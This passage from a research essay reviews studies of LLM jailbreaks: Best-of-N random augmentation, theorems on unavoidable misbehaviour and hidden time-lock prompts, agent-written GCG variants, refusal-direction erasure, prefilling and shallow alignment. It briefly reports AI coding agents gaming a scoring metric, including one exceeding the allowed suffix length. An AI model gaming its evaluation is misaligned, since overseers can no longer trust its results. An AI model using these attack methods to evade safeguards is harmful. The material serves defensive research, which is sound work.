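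A better search could take fewer attempts. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests bandit algorithms, which try known jailbreaks and increasingly favour those that have worked. When the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks, leaving only the ten worst, the algorithms still succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20% for choosing uniformly at random.

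Timm and colleagues also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target, because running such a search for thousands of variants would take too many resources. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Whether the cost claim holds therefore depends on the attacker, since a government can easily pay for weeks of expert work and a lone amateur usually can't.

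Gleave has moved away from the cost claim. He has worked on attacks of this kind for a decade, and for most of that time he was convinced that the problem had no solution. He now thinks defenders can have the advantage in one important case, when an attacker wants long and detailed help with a harmful request. The attacker must then get the model to understand the request and keep working on it for thousands of tokens without any monitor flagging it, whereas fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label.

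### Behaviour with a non-zero probability

Some theorists have tried to show that defences of a certain kind must fail whatever their developers do. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

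P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α tiny. A prompt then works like evidence about which component is producing the text:

odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

An attacker who enters text typical of P₋ therefore raises the odds of that component. Each sentence adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. If β is 10 and α is e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion), the odds of the ill-behaved component are about 1 to 22,000 after one sentence, 1 to 1 after two, and about 22,000 to 1 after three. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models.

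The theorem guarantees a prompt of no more than

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, where ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of P₋. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, further training buys very little. With β = 10, making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. Wolf and colleagues also show that a protective system prompt makes the required attack longer, roughly in proportion to its own length, but doesn't prevent it.

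They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. Since nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to show the negative side of agreeableness and used text from that copy as the prompt. The ordinary model drifted towards the bad behaviour after about three sentences, as the formula predicted.

The result requires more than a non-zero probability of the behavior, though readers often take it to cover anything a model could output. The ill-behaved component must stay distinguishable from the well-behaved one however long the text gets, and it must remain ill-behaved after any prompt. It is hard to know whether, for example, the ability to give accurate help with a nerve agent meets these conditions. The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, while a useful jailbreak needs a long and correct answer. And it applies to a model with fixed weights, not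 to a service with separate filters around it.

An attacker still has to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues could use a fine-tuned copy as a substitute for the hidden component because they had the weights, which someone attacking a commercial model would not have. They note that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, since better training makes the required attack longer. But a three-sentence attack is well within any realistic limit, so such a limit would offer little protection if their estimates carry over to current models.

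The theorem gives some support to the cost claim. It doesn't support the mechanisms claim, because every prompt in the proof works the same way, by resembling the text of the ill-behaved component.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognize

A developer could accept that the model is vulnerable and try to filter out bad prompts before they reach it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can do this. Their proof hides a harmful request in the choices that anyone writing an innocent prompt has to make. For example, if a sentence can open in four equally natural ways, the choice of opening can encode two bits of information and still look normal.

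The hidden bits contain an encrypted request and a time-lock puzzle, whose solution is the key. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times over, is divided by n. As far as cryptographers know, someone who has only n must do the t squarings one after another, and more computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows that n is the product of two primes, which gives a shortcut.

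In a toy example, n = 35, r = 3 and t = 10. A solver starts with 3 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time, and gets 11. The maker knows that 35 = 5 × 7, so they can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, which is 16. Computing 3¹⁶ takes only four squarings and gives the same answer. With realistic numbers, the solver may need billions of squarings, while the maker's method stays short.

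Ball and colleagues set the puzzle so that the model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic because developers want filters to use little compute. The second is that the model searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and no developer would build such a model on purpose. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

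A much milder version of the same gap also occurs in practice. Gleave mentions simple ciphers that a model reads easily but an input filter misses. A developer can fix that with a more capable filter, at some cost, whereas the proof rules out every filter below a certain speed.

Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about the limits of output filters. It applies when harm is itself hard to recognize, as in a business plan that quietly suggests excluding certain clients. They accept that where harm is easy to recognize, an output filter is easy to build. Instructions for making a known poison are much closer to that case. The proofs also don't cover defences with access to the model's internals, such as monitors of its internal activity.

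*The Defense Trilemma* (2026), another impossibility result, covers wrappers that preserve the model's usefulness and rewrite prompts continuously, so that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. The paper explicitly excludes safety training, discontinuous filters, combinations of several defences, and human review, so the theorem does not apply to a service that has all of these.

### Ten thousand random variations

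Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists, but an attacker also wants to know how many attempts it will take to find one. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* for about the simplest search there is. Their program randomly changes the letters and capitals in a harmful request, sends it, and repeats this with new changes until a reply counts as harmful or it has made N attempts. The search uses no attacker model, and failed attempts don't guide later ones.

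With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 0.6% of the time. Many of the successes came early. A run on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of the requests.

The success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, close to a power law:

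−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

Two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, give rough values of a = 3.2 and b = 0.28. With these values, every tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) by almost half. The curve would reach 90% at about 220,000 attempts and 99% at about a billion. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the method may eventually jailbreak any request, but note that this needs testing at much larger N. Even if they are right, jailbreaking the last few requests could be very expensive.

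We would expect this slow growth if requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half of the requests and a 0.01% chance on the other half. The overall success rate is then 32% after 100 attempts, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. Attempts on the easy requests soon succeed, so later gains come mostly from the hard ones.

Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result after 10,000, or 7,200 for images and audio, and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. Their predictions tended to be too low where the final success rate was high, which suggests that the real curve bends. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it does. In its model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the exponent b rises slowly as N grows. An attacker therefore needs fewer attempts to reach the highest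 success rates than a fixed power law would predict, and the billion above may be a considerable overestimate.

The model was fitted on up to 100 variations per request and predicted results at 10,000. Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that growth becomes exponential at large N, but Biroli thinks this could be an artefact of small test sets. That is plausible, because once only one request is still refused, the chance that it stays refused must fall exponentially. Biroli's evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, mostly with random noise added inside the model instead of to the text. The theory does not cover attacks that learn from earlier attempts, such as GCG or PAIR.

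An attacker can't get the same benefit by repeating one prompt. Hughes and colleagues compared the two approaches on three models, with 500 attempts each, and random changes worked at least three times as well as repeating the plain request. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) states that the attempts must really differ, because of randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence, and recommends that researchers report how many of the replies were distinct.

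Best-of-N also illustrates the claim about strings but not the other claims. It can produce endless strings, but they all come from the same few kinds of random change. Most are not reliable jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time. Sorting strings into those that work and those that don't is therefore a little misleading, since many have some chance of working and one lucky attempt can make them look reliable.

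### Estimating the share of unseen families

None of this evidence settles whether attackers will run out of new mechanisms. There is, however, a standard way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) traces to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing published in 1953, uses the families that appear exactly once:

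chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen family ≈ families seen once ÷ number of attacks.

Suppose a tester has collected 500 successful attacks and sorted them into families, 12 of which have only one member. The estimated chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is 12/500, or 2.4%. This works because, if the tester removed one of the 500 attacks at random and treated it as the next to arrive, it would belong to a family not seen among the other 499 in 12 cases out of 500.

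If the chance that a new attack belongs to an unseen family is indeed 2.4%, the probability that at least one of the next 100 attacks does is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91%.

Software testers already use this method. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest, where a few species are common and most are rare. If a fuzzer has run for a week without finding a vulnerability, the method estimates the risk that the next input will reveal one. Böhme tested the method on six open-source programs, using more than eight months of computing time in total, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

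The estimate assumes that each attack is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A search that learns breaks this assumption. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the probability of finding a particular error rises as a fuzzer learns which inputs are promising, and developed new estimators to correct for this. Jailbreaks are a harder case because the target also changes.

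Suppose the developer responds to those 500 attacks with a fix that stops 99% of attacks from known families and none from unseen families. If the attacker doesn't change its behavior, about 24 of its next 1,000 attacks that would have worked before the fix come from unseen families, and all 24 still work. Of the 976 from known families, about 10 still work. Unseen families now account for 24 of the 34 successes, or 71%, up from an estimated 2.4% before the fix. An attacker who notices which attacks still work will concentrate on them and raise that share further.

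The estimate can also be misleadingly low before any fix. An attacker model that has learned to repeat one trick will produce almost no families with a single member, which makes the estimate low. That estimate may be right for that attacker, but a person with different ideas would draw attacks from another distribution.

Even with independent attacks and a fixed target, the 2.4% estimate depends on how the tester defines a family as well as on the attacks themselves. If the tester sorts the same 500 attacks into seven broad families, each with dozens of members, no family appears only once and the estimate is zero. If every distinct string is its own family, all 500 appear once and the estimate is 100%. A tester could also classify every attack that transforms a prompt as an instance of h4rm3l's general-purpose code primitive, and so never record a new family among them.

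## Whether automated attacks are new in kind

Premise 3 holds that some of what search finds lies outside the known families, or fits them in name only. Since a tester can make almost any attack fit by drawing the families broadly, testing the premise requires a definition of "new" that does not depend on the labels. An attack can be new at three levels:

1. It is a new string if nobody has used that exact text before.
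2. It is a new technique if a tester could not have written it by combining known primitives and changing their settings.
3. It has a new root cause if it would still work after developers removed whatever property of the model lets the known attacks through.

A role-play prompt with a new character is only a new string. The first request written in a cipher used a new technique, but perhaps did not exploit a new root cause. Ciphers and translations into rare languages are different techniques, but both might work because developers trained the model to refuse mostly on requests in plain English. If so, the same fix would stop both.

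Search routinely produces new strings, but the attacker models and fuzzers above mostly recombined techniques that people had supplied. Root causes are harder to study because nobody can remove a weakness from a model as cleanly as a programmer deletes a faulty line of code. Researchers must infer them from models' behavior and internal activity.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) tests how much novelty an automated search can produce when the search algorithm itself can be rewritten. Its researchers asked AI coding agents to improve algorithms like GCG. The agents wrote only the programs that search for suffixes, not the jailbreaks themselves. The main agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 published algorithms and a script that scored each new one by its token-forcing loss under a fixed computing budget. In each round,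 the agent read the earlier results, wrote a variant, ran it and used the score to decide what to try next.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The suffix had to make the model classify a harmful request as safe. The agent practised on a single request, for 100 rounds in each of two runs. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the best algorithms from the agent's two runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

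In another test, the agents developed algorithms for a more abstract task, making small open models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. The agents had not used that model or prompt injection when developing the algorithms.

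The researchers also found that most of the improvements came from merging parts of published algorithms and tuning their settings. A single merged design went through 46 further versions that changed only settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a stalled search. One of these, iterated local search, was already a standard method in optimization.

The agents also depended on the library of published algorithms. Starting with only GCG, Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, reached 6.03 with only GCG and 1.06 with the full library. Even when they started with only GCG, the agents could use the internet, where Opus 4.6 found and adopted another published method.

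*Claudini* suggests that the setup may have limited invention. The agents could only test complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher would try out half-formed ideas and look closely at failures. The researchers therefore call their results a lower bound, which seems right, especially as newer models have since replaced the ones behind these agents. The agents also put some of their ingenuity into gaming the scoring. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack algorithm, and late in one run Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the allowed limit.

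But *Claudini* measures the novelty of algorithms, not of the prompts they produce. Its algorithms minimize the same loss as GCG and produce the same kind of suffix, so even a completely original algorithm might find only suffixes that a tester would classify the same way as GCG's. The higher success rates therefore strengthen premise 1 but provide little evidence about premise 3.

### Two causes in the training

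Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) make the best-known case for a short list of root causes in *Jailbroken*. The taxonomy by Peláez-González and colleagues takes two of its training weaknesses from this paper. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break an instruction or read very oddly. The other is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so an attacker can put a request in a form that the model understands but has never learned to refuse.

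Wei and colleagues designed attacks from these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both 2023 models. In one attack, they told the model to open its reply in a way that would make a refusal unnatural. This worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. When the opening was a neutral greeting instead, 6% worked, close to the 3% for the plain requests. The difference fits the competing-objectives explanation, since the two prompts differed only in whether the opening conflicted with refusing.

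Combinations were much stronger, reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. One joined three techniques that had separately worked on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests to Claude. Together they worked on 21, at least four more than the three had covered separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) derives this kind of result from mismatched generalization, since a combination can lie further from the safety training data than any of its parts. The four extra requests support this explanation, but only weakly.

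Wei and colleagues also asked the models to invent their own disguises for a request, and Claude and GPT-4 both proposed ones from the encoding family. Claude suggested Base64, a standard encoding that was already among the researchers' attacks. GPT-4 suggested Spanish written with numbers and symbols in place of similar-looking letters.

### One direction for refusal

Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models they tested. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They computed the refusal direction, the harmful-minus-harmless difference described earlier, and then erased it:

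x′ = x − (x · r) r.

Here x is a list of numbers representing the model's activity at some point, and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the part along r is removed and the rest is unchanged.

When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. The erasure hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But erasure worked less well on Llama 2. The 7-billion-weight version complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt and only 22.6% with it, so the system prompt seems to support refusal through something other than this direction.

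Arditi and colleagues also examined one suffix found by search, on a small Qwen model. A harmful request normally produced strong activity along the refusal direction, and the activity stayed strong when a random suffix was added. The suffix found by search reduced the activity to about the level of a harmless request. Although unreadable, this suffix acted on the same component that the researchers had erased by hand.

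Later findings are more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of refusals, including refusals made because the model lacks an ability or needs more information. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. The paper explains this as a shared core with additional parts for each kind of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites research that found whole families of directions that can control refusal.

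Even if removing a single direction in a model's activations stopped it from refusing any request, that would not show that jailbreaks have a single cause. An individual jailbreak could prevent refusal in some other way.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose a narrower cause in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

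A version of Llama 2 with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers started its reply with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by making the model likely to start with such a phrase.

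To see whether developers' models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions at each position k of a harmful answer:

Dₖ = Σ P_trained(t) × log( P_trained(t) / P_untrained(t) ).

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and each probability depends on the request and the answer so far. Dₖ is zero when the two versions make the same predictions. Dₖ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues think this happens because people rarely write sample answers that start harmfully and then refuse. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening for later training to penalize.

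This would explain several attacks that look unrelated. GCG makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the reply. Repeated sampling with unusual settings eventually produces a reply that doesn't start with a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first tokens most, and six training steps raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

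The diagnosis also suggests training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues found that this meaningfully improved resistance to the suffix, prefilling and sampling attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a different training method but also suppressed harmful text deep into the reply, and its models resisted prefilling better. Of the proposed causes, shallow training comes closest to the definition of a root cause, because reducing it weakens several attacks.

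But securing an agreeable opening does not fully explain even how the suffixes work. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that GCG suffixes made prefilling attacks more effective than random suffixes did. If a suffix only secured an agreeable opening, it would add little once the attacker had supplied one.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. So the model has information it could use to stop, but ordinary safety training apparently doesn't teach it to use that information.

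### One correction for many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested more directly whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. They studied 26 types on seven open models. For each type that worked well enough on a model, they averaged the change it made to the model's activity:

jailbreak vector = average of (activity with jailbreak − activity without).

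They then took prompts that had already succeeded, including some of other types, and subtracted this vector while the model wrote its reply. If the types worked in unrelated ways, a vector from one type should do little to stop the others.

On Vicuna 13B, only 2.3% of the successful jailbreaks still worked on average after the researchers subtracted a jailbreak vector, compared with 66% after they subtracted a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the vector from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the sample on all three models where they tried it, although those suffixes look nothing like a role-play prompt.

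On most models, the vectors pointed partly away from a "harmfulness" direction, which suggests that jailbreaks lower the model's internal estimate of how harmful a request is. When Ball and colleagues removed this component from the vectors, 48% of jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B still worked after the correction, up from 2.3%. On MPT 7B, the figure rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so its vectors must have had something else in common. Also, the jailbreaks that lowered the estimate most were not the most successful. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the estimate is a central mechanism but not the only one.

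The result could also mean that subtracting a jailbreak vector pushes a model toward refusal in general, which would stop jailbreaks whatever their cause. Arditi and colleagues could make a model refuse almost anything by pushing its activity in a particular direction. The correction didn't simply break the models, since scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 5 points for all but one model, which lost 16. But that test doesn't show how often the corrected models would refuse ordinary requests. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and another standard encoding, which are textbook cases of mismatched generalization.

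### Probes that miss unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activity at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed.

The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack methods they had been trained on, and over 80% on three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted attack usually averaged below 70%, and was often worse than guessing. If successful jailbreaks had one simple internal signature, a probe trained on nine of them should also detect the tenth.

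They also used the probes to steer the models, as Ball and colleagues had done with vectors. A linear probe adds up the numbers in the model's activity with fixed weights, while a non-linear one can also respond to combinations of them. Steering with a non-linear probe raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, compared with 28% for a linear one. Steering to reduce compliance lowered it to 5% with the non-linear probe and 15% with the linear one. This suggests that some of the relevant features are non-linear. However, the non-linear probes were no better at recognizing unfamiliar attacks, so non-linearity alone doesn't explain why the probes failed to transfer.

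The three studies of internal activity differ in what they compared:

| | Arditi and colleagues | Ball and colleagues | Kirch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights | 7, with 3 to 14 billion | 5, with 3 to 8 billion |
| Attacks | One suffix, in a side experiment | 26 types | 35 methods |
| Prompts compared | Harmful and harmless | The same request with and without a jailbreak | Successful and failed attacks |
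| Main test | Does changing one direction change refusal? | Does one type's vector stop the others? | Does a probe recognize an unfamiliar attack? |
| Features | Linear | Linear | Linear and non-linear |

The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues got most of their results from older models that were easy to jailbreak. But both teams also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and their findings differ there too. Subtracting a jailbreak vector left 14% of successful attacks working on that model, compared with 57% for a random vector, while the probes still had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Ball and colleagues had only three types of jailbreak that worked on the model, so the comparison is limited.

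The difference in method probably matters more. Many infections cause fever, and one drug can lower the fever in all of them, but a blood test for malaria will not detect flu. Ball and colleagues found something like the drug, and Kirch and colleagues failed to find a general blood test. Both results can be correct, and an intervention that works against many attacks doesn't show that those attacks work the same way.

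Neither result is conclusive. A probe could rank an unfamiliar attack's prompts correctly and still misclassify most of them if the attack shifted all their scores up or down. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect. On the other side, *Minionese* cites work in which some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's internal signal of harmfulness remained. That would mean jailbreaks can work in at least two ways, by hiding the harm from the model or by preventing the model from refusing harm it has detected.

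Evidence from transfer between models is also ambiguous. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 33 jailbreak strategies. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also made attacks on the imitator more effective against the original. Angell and colleagues conclude that the flaw lies in how models represent text as well as in their safety training. This helps explain why jailbreaks transfer, but similar models could share many separate weaknesses as easily as one.

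In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suffixes optimized on different models activated overlapping sets of internal features. The average overlap was 0.36, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. A comparison with failed suffixes would be more informative, because some of the overlap may come from the suffixes being gibberish rather than from what makes them succeed.

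### Bugs and useful patterns

An older debate about image classifiers casts doubt on the idea that a successful attack exploits a "bug", or malfunction. Attackers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, yet a classifier labels it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often exploit patterns that really do help to identify cats.

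Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and f(x) measures some pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0.

A feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. If a faint texture has an average of 0.3, and invisible changes can lower it by 0.5, the average under attack is −0.2. The texture is useful but fragile, and ordinary training rewards a classifier for using it.

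Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering images until a standard classifier gave each one a wrong, randomly chosen label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. Every label in the training set looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Only the tiny alterations connected the training images with their labels, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

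On this view, the classifier does what its training rewarded, but it relies on patterns that people would not have chosen. Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives similarly involve no separate defect that a developer could remove. They use abilities such as following instructions and staying in character, and the model would be worse without them. But a fooled classifier makes a mistake, while a jailbroken model uses an ability that its developers wanted to restrict.

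The theory is also disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are, arguing that if they were useful, models should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some adversarial images do not use such patterns.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two kinds by training several copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether an image that fools one copy also affects the others. If it does, the attack probably uses a pattern in the data; otherwise they call it an adversarial bug, a blind spot of one copy. A sizable share of attacks using very small changes were bugs, while attacks using larger changes mostly exploited patterns in the data. A training method that makes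 a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights protected specifically against the bugs, so the distinction helps in choosing a fix.

A GCG suffix that fails on every other model looks like a bug in this sense, while a cover story that works on many models looks more like the use of a shared pattern. This is only a rough guide, because Crawford and colleagues compared copies with the same design and training data, and commercial language models differ in both and in their safety training.

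### Explaining a failure or renaming it

A root cause should help someone predict or repair a failure. In its loosest form, "mismatched generalization" does neither, because safety training has, by definition, failed to generalize to any prompt that a model should refuse but doesn't. The explanation would become useful if people could measure, before a jailbreak succeeds, how well the model understands the prompt and how far the prompt is from the safety training data. Outsiders can rarely measure that distance because they don't have the data.

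Mismatched generalization predicts that an encoded request should fail if the model cannot read the encoding, and may start to work when a more capable model can. Wei and colleagues found this pattern with Base64. GPT-3.5 gave unclear replies to 91% of the encoded requests and harmful ones to 3%, while GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 34%. It is hard to see why a more capable model would be easier to attack unless its abilities had outgrown its safety training. But mismatched generalization doesn't predict which readable encodings will work. GPT-4 complied with only 9% of requests that replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, and the theory doesn't explain why safety training would have covered those better than Base64.

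Its advice about repairs is similarly broad. Wei and colleagues recommend that safeguards be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter can't classify a message it can't decode. This is a sensible rule for filter design, but it doesn't tell a developer which examples to train on next. For competing objectives, they suggest developers may have to build human values into pre-training. That would be more a new way of making models than a repair.

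Shallow training is a more informative explanation, but a narrower one. It identifies the part of the reply where protection is weak, suggests what training data could strengthen it, and gives developers a quantity to measure afterwards. However, it explains only why a model fails to recover from a bad opening, not why a role-play prompt produces that opening.

The answer to premise 3 therefore depends on how broadly the causes are defined. None of the attacks described here that were found by automated search clearly requires a cause beyond competing objectives, mismatched generalization and poor robustness, but those categories are so broad that almost any attack would fit. Narrower definitions would make the categories more useful, but some attacks would fall outside them. Premise 3 stands in both cases, but not because the attacks are automated. A cipher prompt written by a person fits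 "mismatched generalization" just as loosely as one found by a program.

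## How software vulnerabilities trace back to defects

Premise 5 is that software differs from models because its vulnerabilities trace to discrete defects, which engineers can find and remove by class. This seems plausible, since the candidate root causes in models were either too broad to guide a repair or too narrow to cover most attacks. But people who draw this contrast often compare the number of jailbreak prompts with the number of software bugs, which confuses inputs with causes. A single bug can have more inputs that trigger it than anyone could list.

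### One missing check

Suppose a server sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name. It receives a message of n bytes and carries out one instruction:

copy all n bytes of the message into the space for the name.

If n is greater than 64, the program writes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The programmer forgot a bounds check, a test that the data fits, and can repair the server by adding one before the copy:

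if n > 64, reject the message.

The weakness here is a type of mistake, copying data without checking its size. The vulnerability is the instance of that mistake in this server. An exploit is a message that takes advantage of the vulnerability, perhaps by overwriting a stored address so that the server runs the attacker's code.

If the server accepts messages of up to 1,000 bytes, more than 10²⁴⁰⁸ different messages are too long for the space, and every one of them overruns the memory. GCG has only 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, and most of them don't work. Attackers therefore have a practically unlimited number of successful inputs against a server with a single bug, so Premise 1 doesn't distinguish models from software, even if it is true of models.

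The added line stops all of these messages, because the program copies nothing when n is greater than 64, and the data fits when n is 64 or less. These cases cover every message, so the proof doesn't require testing each message. Honest users lose nothing, since names over 64 bytes never worked properly.

The example is an easy case for premise 5 because the programmer can find the cause, fix it without side effects and verify the fix. These steps are harder, sometimes much harder, in real software.

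### 57,142 crashes and nine fixes

A fuzzer run on that server would report thousands of crashes, and the programmer would need a way to tell that one bug caused them all. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) says that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective and has no easy answer, but it offers a working definition. Two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if a single minimal fix stops both crashes. The fix must be minimal because a change that made the program reject every input would stop every crash, and all the bugs would then count as one.

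The researchers applied this definition to cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated names readable. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, had found 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version. The researchers built 812 versions of the program from its development history and ran every input on every version to see which change had stopped which crash. They also used tools that report memory errors even when a program doesn't crash, because a change can hide an error without fixing it. They read each relevant change by hand and split one large batch into five separate fixes.

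Nine bug fixes accounted for all but 102 of the crashing inputs. Three of the nine bugs caused almost 98% of the crashes, while one had only two crashing inputs. Every fuzzer run found the three common bugs, but none found all nine.

The results also show that counting inputs can easily mislead. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant. Comparing jailbreak tools by the number of distinct prompts they produce could mislead in the same way. Nobody has 812 versions of a model that differ by one small change each. Developers can run old jailbreaks on a new model, as OpenAI does, but successive models differ in so many ways that developers can't tell what stopped a jailbreak that fails.

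### Shortcuts for sorting crashes

Testers can't compare fixes for a bug that hasn't been fixed yet, so they sort crashes by their symptoms. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) lists three methods: comparing the functions that were running when the program crashed, comparing which parts of the code ran for each input, and tracing the data backwards from the crash. Stack hashing, one of the oldest and most common techniques, is an example of the first. It treats crashes as the same bug if the last few functions in their call chains have the same names.

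*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* uses a short program to illustrate the problem. A function called "format" damages a piece of text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output". The program crashes in "output", although the mistake is in "format". Two other functions, f and g, can each start this chain. A tester who looks at the last three functions in the chain correctly counts one bug. A tester who looks at the last five counts two, because f appears in one chain and g in the other. A tester who looks at only the last two can't distinguish this crash from one caused by another faulty function that also passes its text to "prepare".

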